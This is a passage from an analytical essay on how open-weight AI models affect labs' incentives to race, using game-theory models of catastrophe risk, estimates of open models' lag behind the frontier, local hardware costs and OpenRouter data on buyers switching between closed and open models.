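H is the danger that builds up over the whole period, so e^(−H) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. T is the number of months until the laboratory finishes, and r is the rate at which it discounts later rewards. B is the value of a surviving laboratory. Π is a commercial prize, and p is the chance of winning it, which is higher for laboratories that finish earlier.

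Suppose one more month of delay would reduce H by V. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, none gains or loses a head start, so waiting the month is worthwhile if V is at least the discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing laboratory waits only if V is at least 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that threshold, the risk of losing the prize to a rival accounts for 7.5, and the remaining 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

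In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they devote 0.06% of it to that research and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes all its capability findings at once. They now share a single frontier, which depends on their average research effort, z. With N laboratories, each one's payoff becomes

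e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N).

Nobody can get ahead, so everyone's chance of the prize is 1/N and the last bracket is constant. If one laboratory does a little more research, the average rises by 1/N of that amount. The time it saves and the danger it adds are therefore both 1/N of what they would be if every laboratory did the same. In calculus, the effect on the logarithm of the payoff is

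(1/N) × (rτ(z) − H′(z)),

where τ(z) is the number of months that a unit of average research saves and H′(z) is the danger it adds. The laboratory stops where this equals zero. The factor 1/N makes no difference to that point, which is where H′(z)/τ(z) equals r. The ratio on the left is V, so this is exactly the condition for the common rule.

Publication removes the reward for being first. It also makes each laboratory bear the full danger of its own research, because its discoveries now speed everyone up. Both effects are needed here. If publication only removed the reward, the laboratories would put 0.33% of their computing power into research and finish in 55 months.

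Lost profit doesn't cause this slowdown. B and Π drop out of the condition, so the laboratories would slow down by the same amount whether publication left the prize intact or destroyed most of it. The payoff in Gan's model also excludes income from customers during the takeoff period, and no laboratory in the model can run out of money. The result is therefore a separate argument that openness could slow the frontier, and can't confirm the argument about training budgets.

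These numbers come from a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months follow from those inputs. The slowdown also depends on delay making AI safer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even laboratories under a common rule would not slow down in Gan's scenario.

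### From published findings to published weights

Real open models are far from Gan's ideal. Gan notes that a developer that releases its model late still has a head start, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Releasing weights also differs from publishing findings, because weights needn't reveal how a developer trained its model. Gan's result also requires every laboratory to publish. If only the followers do, the closed laboratories can learn from them while keeping their own discoveries secret, and will continue competing with each other.

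A free follower might instead change how much a head start is worth. Gan doesn't apply the model to this case, but some of its other calculations are relevant. If a head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize by half as much, racing laboratories finish in about 29 months instead of 18. Halving the prize's share of the industry's total value has the same effect. If a head start matters twice as much, they finish in less than 15 months. Free models would therefore tend to slow laboratories down if they let customers do without the leader, and speed them up if they left only the leader with anything to sell.

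Free models could also change the number of competing laboratories. In the main version of Gan's model, two laboratories take about 28 months, three take 18, and four take less than 15. Open models would then speed up the race if they helped a newcomer reach the frontier, and slow it down if they drove a laboratory out. This version assumes that an extra laboratory doesn't by itself add to the total danger. If each laboratory adds its own danger, the incentive from the prize stops growing after the third laboratory, and a fourth need not make the others work faster.

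*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn continuing profits until a disaster ends both incomes. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain mutual restraint. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at every stage no longer is. At intermediate levels of danger, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

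Restraint would be harder in that middle range if a developer of free models kept going whatever anyone else did. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Racing throughout is worth 0.3448 to the leader, in units of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing. The leader therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both held back. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models for longer. Their model assumes that development costs nothing, so it can't show whether lost profits would leave a laboratory unable to pay for the race.

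### Hurry and confidence

A commenter on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* imagined a laboratory that wants profit but would also prefer not to push the frontier too fast. Without free competitors, it could keep earning money from its current model and develop the next one slowly. As free models got closer to its own, it would have to work faster to stay ahead, and if they caught up anyway, it would go bankrupt.

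Someone pointed out in reply that reluctance alone doesn't produce this pattern. If the laboratory's dislike of being ahead grows in proportion to its lead over the free model, that dislike has the same effect as multiplying revenue by a constant, and the free model still cancels out of the decision to upgrade. The commenter agreed that the argument needs either something nonlinear or a laboratory with inconsistent preferences.

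Suppose, for instance, that the laboratory's satisfaction is the square root of its lead, so that each extra unit of lead adds less satisfaction than the one before. An upgrade that extends its lead from 4 units to 9 raises its satisfaction by 1, from 2 to 3. If the free model improves by 3 units, the same upgrade extends the lead from 1 unit to 6 and raises satisfaction by about 1.4, from 1 to 2.4, so the free model's improvement has made the upgrade more attractive. A laboratory that mainly wants the prestige of having the best model might behave like this, but one that maximised profit in jessicata's model would not.

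A laboratory might also hurry to sell its next model before a free one arrives. In the earlier example of a million customers, each day's delay cost the laboratory the $300,000 that the upgrade would have added while the free model was behind the old closed one. The loss would be the same if no free model were coming, and it would fall to $200,000 a day once the free model overtook the old closed one. The free model's approach therefore makes the upgrade worth less in total without making a day's delay more expensive. Hurrying makes more sense if customers who leave for the free model are unlikely to return.

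The commenter who expected confident founders to react slowly to poor profit prospects added that competition from free models would meanwhile push them to stay ahead. But founders don't usually pay for frontier training themselves, so their confidence can delay the effect of falling returns only while investors or a parent company share it. That could still be several years.

Confidence also makes it harder to infer incentives from behaviour. A post on the AI Impacts blog compares AI developers to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort doesn't show that the event rewards chess. Similarly, a laboratory that speeds up after a free release may be making a mistake, so its haste doesn't prove that the release made speed more profitable.

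### States that catch up

Governments may race for reasons that have little to do with profit. A commenter on jessicata's post suggested that open models could draw lagging governments into the race. Someone objected that the same would apply to a company that was behind. The reply was that open models make it easier for a company to train its own model but also make that model less profitable, and that a government cares much less about the lost profit.

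How much a company gains from its model depends on how much better it is than the free one. A government's gains might work differently, because it might believe that the first country or coalition to build a large enough lead over everyone else would prevail in economic or military competition. Small improvements would be worth little to such a government unless they gave it that lead. An open model could help a state that was behind reach such a lead, or prevent the leader from reaching it by helping everyone else catch up.

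*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the theft of models could weaken the incentive to race. If two states are racing and the loser can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner won't stay ahead for long. Winning is then less valuable and losing is less harmful, so both states have less reason to race. Publishing weights would have a similar effect only if they were the leader's, because a state that keeps its best model secret holds its lead until others build something equivalent.

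How much open models weaken a leading state's motive to race depends on how long a lead it needs to gain a lasting advantage. If it needs to be a year ahead, open models that follow four months behind could make the race look pointless. If a few weeks are enough, they would barely affect its reasons for racing, while still making it cheaper for other states to join. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they assume that each side builds its own AI and can't learn from the other's.

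## How close are open models to the frontier, and which run locally?

The best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been between two and eight months behind the best closed ones. Estimates vary because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another. Models small enough to run on an ordinary computer are further behind.

### Matching dates on an index

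A common way to measure the gap is to give every model a single score that combines many tests, then find when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, which was 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. The lag at release had been 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, it was 175 days.

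These figures give each model's lag at its smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead averages the lag over a whole period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open model as level with the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a lenient rule. If Epoch had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

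The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. The best estimate of its score was 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, so the two models could count as level only under the lenient rule.

Both methods measure the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched. Dean Ball's argument about profits depends instead on how long open models will take to match a closed model released today. Nobody can know that until it happens, and it will differ from the past lag if either side speeds up.

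The lag in months also doesn't show how much better the closed model is, which is what customers pay for in jessicata's model. Epoch's average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla put the gap at five points by 1 September, after Kimi K3's release. If the frontier advances faster, the same lag means a larger difference in capability. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put that model at least four and probably six months behind, fewer than before, "but the months are denser now".

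### Task lengths and blind votes

A second kind of measure uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of a software task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and got a lag of 4.4 months. On its figures, closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months and is 1.74 times as long as that of open models at the same date. The lag L is the time closed models take to grow by that ratio:

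2^(L/5.5) = 1.74, so L ≈ 4.4 months.

Open models' time horizon has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up with the frontier in about 11 months. The data support that forecast only weakly, because few test tasks are long enough to distinguish the strongest models. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its test set to 228 tasks, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

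Preference ratings use people's votes. On the site Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site turns the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 100-point lead in Arena's ratings means winning about 64% of the time, as the investor Tunguz (2026) explains. Kimi K3 won Arena's blind tests of front-end coding in July, so it had no lag by that measure. In Arena's general text ratings, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

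Votes on short exchanges show which answers people like, and those may not be the most useful for difficult work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 92 Elo points above Kimi K3 in a test of professional tasks graded by experts. Under the Elo formula, a lead of that size means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

### One model, several lags

There are at least five estimates of how far Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, lags behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared its score on an Artificial Analysis index with those of earlier closed models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, used its own tests of general and hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, used two kinds of hacking test, a set of 70 narrow tasks and a long attack on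 a simulated network.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking ability (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also vary, from five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks to about eight months behind on CAISI's overall measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

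Part of the difference may come from whether developers can see the questions in advance. Epoch points to evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. A 2026 analysis of 17 tests, posted on an online forum, estimated the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private-test estimate could be too high, because private testers often send their questions to outside hosts, where a faulty set-up can make an open model perform worse than it should.

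Özcan and colleagues cite a higher estimate from a 2024 Epoch report, which put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch later used a composite measure and found an average lag of only three months from January 2023 to October 2025, a period that began before that report. Most of the apparent fall from as much as 22 months to four is therefore probably due to the change of method rather than to open models steadily catching up, and by the composite measure the lag has grown slightly.

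Recent results for hacking are mixed too. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for the 2026 models. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post, extended the falling trend in the lag on an Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that date, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

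### What the tests miss

Small differences in reliability matter more in long jobs. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. If a job has 32 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model succeeds 72% of the time and the second 38%. Real systems can detect and correct some mistakes, so the difference also depends on how well they recover.

AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

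The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was better at recovering from failed approaches over long sessions. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of Irregular's test suites. Closed models solved their first tasks in it early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

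Open models are also weaker on long documents. In a test that required models to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, according to Mozilla.

Developers' own results can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is in everyday use. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But thezvi points out that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, so a buyer who wants quick or cheap answers may get worse ones.

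Buyers also need more than a model. Closed services come with security certifications and options not to store customers' data, while a company that runs an open model itself has to arrange these. Tests of the weights alone don't measure this work or the software that lets a model search files, run programs and check its results.

Laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. These don't affect today's prices, because nobody can buy them, but they count towards how fast the frontier is advancing. Open models could be four months behind what customers can buy and considerably further behind what laboratories have built.

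### How much memory a model needs

The strongest open models, such as Kimi K3, are too large for most personal computers. The memory their weights need is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but they can round it to 4 bits with some loss of accuracy, a process called quantisation. The 816 billion parameters of Meta's Muse Spark Open would take up about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 408 gigabytes at 4 bits. Kimi K3, which Axios reported has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot's download of the model is 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter.

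The computer also needs working memory. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again, and these take up more memory as the text gets longer. For a graphics card, Epoch AI set aside 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte) for a text of about 8,000 tokens, and another 2 for other software. On those assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. With 20,000 tokens, the stored results take up about 15 gibibytes, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

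| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | What can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One RTX 4090 gaming card with 24 GB |
| 40 billion | 20 GB | One RTX 5090, under $2,500 in August 2025 |
| 816 billion (Muse Spark Open) | 408 GB | Two high-memory Mac Studio computers, at several thousand dollars each |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.4 TB | A large data-centre server, at several hundred thousand dollars |

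Each machine in the Mac Studio set-up that Patience reported has to hold at least 204 gigabytes of weights. Kimi K3's download would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s, and the cards alone would cost about $120,000 at $2,500 each.

### What runs on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It fitted trend lines to the scores of the best small open models and the best models overall, then measured the average time between the two lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months on two tests of academic knowledge, and 12.4 months on Arena's preference ratings. Epoch thought the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

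In Epoch's data, for example, a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. That put it between OpenAI's o1 (52 in December 2024) and o3-mini (55 in January 2025).

The lag may be longer for the newest large models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk for AI engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier at its release, so the forecast implies a total lag of around two years.

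Choosing a small model can mean giving up more capability than choosing an open one. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model of any size was three index points behind the closed leader. The best model that fits on one server was ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 below.

But a small model can replace a paid one without matching the frontier, as long as it is good enough for a particular job. Further progress in other models may then not matter for that job. One developer in an online discussion had access to both Opus 4.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and sometimes preferred the small one for programming. It automated much of the boring work but needed close supervision, which helped the developer keep understanding the code. Local models are therefore most likely to compete for routine work, as the free model did in the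 earlier example.

### Owning a machine or buying tokens

Owning hardware has a high fixed cost and a low cost per token, so it saves money only with heavy use. If a machine costs H, and a million tokens cost e in electricity or p from a hosting provider, the owner breaks even after H/(p − e) million tokens.

Suppose someone buys a $2,500 card for a computer they already have, and the card lasts three years. It processes an average of 1,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output, and uses 600 watts while running. With electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens cost 2.5 cents. The table compares yearly costs at the 2025 OpenRouter averages given earlier, 23 cents per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

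| Tokens a day | Own card | Hosted open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $842 | $84 | $679 |
| 10 million | $925 | $840 | $6,789 |
| 50 million | $1,290 | $4,198 | $33,945 |

The card becomes cheaper than the hosted open model at about 11 million tokens a day, and cheaper than the closed model at about 1.2 million. This comparison favors the card, because many of the hosted models are too large to run on it and hosts may charge less than average for smaller ones. But someone who already owns the card for gaming pays only for electricity, about $9 a year at a million tokens a day.

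Large models need much heavier use to justify buying hardware. Suppose a company could buy and run a server big enough for GLM-5.2 for $300,000 over three years. AISI estimated that one attempt at its long hacking test, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 at Z.ai's prices. The server would pay for itself only if the company ran about six jobs of that size every day for three years. At one job a day, buying the tokens would cost about $50,000 over the same period.

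A host can keep such a server busy by serving many customers. It can also answer them more efficiently, because a chip has to read weights from memory to write each token, and answers written at the same time can share much of that reading. A person using a machine alone gets neither advantage.

Running a model also takes a lot of work. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge in using open models, and 23% named deploying, hosting or scaling them. Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough.

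Most competition from open models therefore probably comes through hosts, although nobody can count local use directly because no seller records it. Local use puts the most pressure on prices where people already own a suitable machine or have enough routine work to keep one busy.

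## Do buyers switch from closed models to open ones?

On OpenRouter, where switching models is easy, buyers mostly stayed with closed models in 2025 but used open ones for most of their tokens in 2026. Surveys of larger companies show much less switching, though most predate the 2026 shift. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending, because closed models cost several times as much per token.

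### What buyers chose in 2025

The 2025 average prices in earlier sections, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, come from Nagle and Yue (2025), *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They collected daily data on the models sold through OpenRouter from May to September 2025, including each model's input and output tokens and the price each host charged. If several hosts sold the same model, Nagle and Yue used the lowest price above zero.

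Nagle and Yue then looked up each model's scores on tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, and in Arena's blind votes. Websites often list the same model under different names, so they matched names with software, then checked uncertain matches and the most heavily used models by hand.

Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. In one week in September, buyers spent about $4.2 million on closed models from the leading developers and $142,000 on open ones. Anthropic received $2.7 million, while DeepSeek, the open-model developer with the highest revenue, received $76,000.

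Price and test scores don't explain this preference. Nagle and Yue fitted the equation

log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × scores + c × open,

where c measures how much less use an open model gets than a closed one with the same price and scores. Their estimates of c run from about −1.0 to −2.1, which means 63% to 88% fewer tokens. When they let the effect of price and scores differ between open and closed models, c was still negative but too imprecise to rule out zero.

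### Could buyers have saved $25 billion?

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much buyers could have saved. For each closed model in each week from June to August, they looked for a cheaper open model that scored higher on a given test. If they found one, they simulated moving all the closed model's tokens to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price, but buyers used GPT-4.1 far more.

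Depending on the test, 71% to 87% of the tokens processed by closed models had such an alternative. In the median simulation, switching cut total spending on the platform by 70.6%. Nagle and Yue applied that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market for model access in 2025, which gave savings of $24.8 billion.

The market estimate is probably too high. It starts from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Nagle and Yue read as showing $3.5 billion of spending in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They fitted a curve on which spending grows tenfold in a year, implying $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025 alone. In their appendix, they also tried two slower curves, which give totals for 2025 of $21.2 billion and $24.9 billion. Those totals would reduce the saving to about $15 billion or $18 billion.

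*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) says the same survey showed spending rising from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If those are yearly rates and spending kept rising steadily, the 2025 total would be about $8.4 billion and the saving about $6 billion. Nagle and Yue's two other methods produce larger market estimates, $43 billion and $60 billion, but they assume that OpenRouter's share of one company's business equals its share of everyone's.

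More seriously, the simulation treats test scores as a measure of quality. It uses one test at a time, so it can replace a programmer's model with one that is better at science questions. Even its programming test consists of competition puzzles, which differ from work on a large existing program. Programming made up nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data. The popular models that the simulation replaced included Claude Sonnet 4, a favourite of programmers. Those who kept paying for it may have valued reliability that the tests didn't measure.

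The simulation also compares prices per token, not per finished job, so it overstates the saving if the open model needs more tokens.

Buyers also passed over cheaper closed models. In early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and scored 73% on a programming test, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 and scored 60%. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that Claude was still used more on OpenRouter, although Gemini was new and its first version there had usage limits.

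Nagle and Yue's reverse simulation supports the same conclusion. They removed the open models and moved their users to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending rose by only 1.0% to 3.5%, because many open models had cheap closed equivalents. Buyers could therefore have saved some of the $24.8 billion without leaving closed models. The estimate shows that buyers cared about much more than price and test scores, but not how much their loyalty to closed models had to do with openness.

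### Why they stayed

Nagle and Yue can't tell from their data why buyers stayed with closed models, but they suggest several reasons. Tests may not measure safety, style or how often a model makes things up. A company may have spent months adapting its prompts and software to one model. An established supplier can be held responsible when something goes wrong, and an unfamiliar host might leak data.

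Some buyers may not have noticed that a better and cheaper model had come out, or may have felt that they wouldn't be blamed for choosing OpenAI. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that wrongly thought using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions to a Chinese model even when it ran on the organisation's own machines.

If buyers stay with closed models out of ignorance, they may leave once they learn more, so laboratories' income is less secure than it looks. If closed models really are more reliable, laboratories can keep charging extra for as long as that remains true.

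### How buyers respond to price and capability

Demirer and colleagues analyzed OpenRouter usage throughout 2025, along with data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the rise to more capable open models and the fall to cheap closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in one popular programming app. The buyers most willing to try cheap open models may also be the quickest to switch to cheap closed ones.

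The size of that swing is doubtful. Nagle and Yue found that open models' share stayed between 15% and 30% from May to September, and Demirer and colleagues say in their own introduction that it was consistently below 30%.

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. But it is hard to tell how buyers would respond if that gap changed, because the prices of closed models rarely changed. Weighted by use, they changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. They also estimate that a 1% price cut increases token use by about 1.1%, but this comes from comparing hosts selling the same open model, so it doesn't show how many buyers would leave a closed one.

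*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis (Lisk, 2026), addresses that question more directly. It grouped each supplier's models into flagship, balanced and value products and followed their prices and use for 27 weeks, up to February 2026. Buyers who left one closed product mostly chose another closed one. When a typical large product became 10% more expensive, use of another product rose by about 1.3% if the two were both open or both closed, and by less than 0.1% if one was open and the other closed.

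Lisk's estimates have some weaknesses. A product's average price could change just because buyers moved to a cheaper model within it, and Lisk had to assume the size of the wider market. Under the main assumption about market size, a 10% price rise loses a seller only about 8% of its tokens, so sellers could have increased their revenue by charging more. Either they were deliberately keeping prices low or the estimate understates how price-sensitive buyers are. The comparison between the two groups held up better when Lisk changed the market-size assumption. But it concerns small price changes, and a much better open model could attract buyers whom a slightly cheaper one would not.

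Many buyers don't need the best model. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on the index Demirer and colleagues used, but about 90% of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Both open models and cheap closed ones could do much of this work.

### New customers or lost sales?

A token processed by an open model is a lost sale for a closed laboratory only if the buyer would otherwise have paid for a closed model. Fradkin tracked the use of established models before and after a new one appeared. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of rival models did not obviously fall. When Google released the fast, cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, it quickly became popular with no visible drop in the use of other models. Fradkin concluded that Gemini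 2.0 Flash had enlarged the market.

Demirer and colleagues later extended this work and found the same pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet mainly replaced Claude 3.7, while Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week without changing the leading models' trends.

These comparisons can't show what would have happened without the release. The market was growing quickly, so an established model could have lost potential customers even as its use rose. The OpenRouter releases they covered were also all of closed models. But the comparisons show that cheap models can create new uses, so counting the tokens processed by open models overstates what closed laboratories lost.

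### The shift in 2026

By June 2026, open models accounted for 69% of the tokens that Tunguz could classify on OpenRouter. They also reached their first majority on a similar service from the web company Vercel, with 56% of tokens in August, according to Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the platform's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Much of the growth came from agents, programs that call a model many times to complete a task. Their share of tokens rose from 19% to 79% over roughly the same period.

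The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November, from 88 cents per million to 14, according to a summary of the study on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), *OpenRouter年度报告*. OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to buyers moving to cheaper open models and 33% to the discount for text that a model has recently read, which agents send repeatedly.

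Total spending on OpenRouter still rose to 8.4 times its earlier level. If closed models began the year with 96% of that spending, as in summer 2025, their share would have had to drop below about 11% for their revenue to fall. It probably stayed well above that, because at 2025 average prices, closed models with 31% of the tokens would still receive about 78% of the spending. So closed laboratories very likely earned more through OpenRouter at the end of the year than at the start, even though they no longer processed most of its tokens. They might have earned even more without open competitors.

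Several news reports of a shift to Chinese models rely on the same marketplace, OpenRouter, so they don't independently confirm one another. According to Quartz (2026), CNBC reported in July 2026 that US companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, with a peak of 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Not every Chinese model is open, but seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and those seven accounted for 83% of the platform's open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网.

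Weekly shares can also depend heavily on one product. In early December, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, 28% fewer than the week before, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. The drop of about 30 trillion tokens was more than five times the whole platform's weekly total a year earlier.

### What larger companies report

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites survey results in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from one of their existing providers. Companies tended to add providers without dropping the old ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of enterprise spending on language models in 2025, leaving 12% for all other developers, open and closed.

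There is less data for 2026. *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*, by the accounting-software firm DualEntry, reports that 83% of the AI-buying companies in its sample paid Anthropic in March and 21% paid OpenRouter. The sample could have been as small as 24 companies, because all the reported percentages are consistent with that size, so the figures are weak evidence about companies in general.

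Large companies may be slower to switch because they have more software to adapt and stricter rules about suppliers. They may also run open models on servers they rent or own, and that use wouldn't appear as payments to a model provider.

### Sending only the hard work to closed models

Buyers can use open models for some work and closed models for the rest. Developers are moving easy and medium-difficulty work to cheap open models, according to Sacra's market-research note *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*. Interconnects says the closed labs are earning their money from the top end of knowledge work.

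One way to divide the work is to try the cheap model first and pass on whatever it can't do. If a cheap attempt costs a, an expensive one costs b, and the cheap model fails on a share h of the tasks, the average cost is

a + hb.

Suppose a buyer tries a cheap open model first and uses a closed model only when the cheap one fails. This saves money whenever the cheap model's failure rate is below 1 − a/b, where a is the cost of an attempt with the cheap model and b is the cost with the closed one. At the 2025 average prices, and with the same number of tokens for each attempt, the buyer saves money even if the cheap model fails 87% of the time. If it fails 30% of the time, the buyer's costs fall by 58% and the closed laboratory loses 70% of its sales to that buyer. In practice, a person or program also has to check the cheap model's answers, and a missed mistake may cost more than the tokens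 saved.

Experiments show that the savings depend on the task. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes FrugalGPT, which tries models in sequence and has cut costs by up to 98% while matching the best model's performance. RouteLLM, which learned from people's preferences which model to use for each question, cut costs by 85% on a test of conversation but only 45% on a test of knowledge.

Few companies seem to have divided their work this way before 2026. On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these companies gave over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the companies were only experimenting with the others. Fradkin found a mix of models in popular programming apps, but an app's total combines the choices of many users, each of whom might use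 just one model.

Agents may have made the practice more common. In November 2026, they accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 54% of what users spent there, so their tokens cost roughly a third as much as other tokens. Agents' use of cheaper models could explain the difference, but so could discounts for repeated text.

If routing spreads, it would first reduce the laboratories' income from existing models. It wouldn't necessarily make the next model less worth building, as the earlier example of routine and hard work showed.

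### What marketplace data leave out

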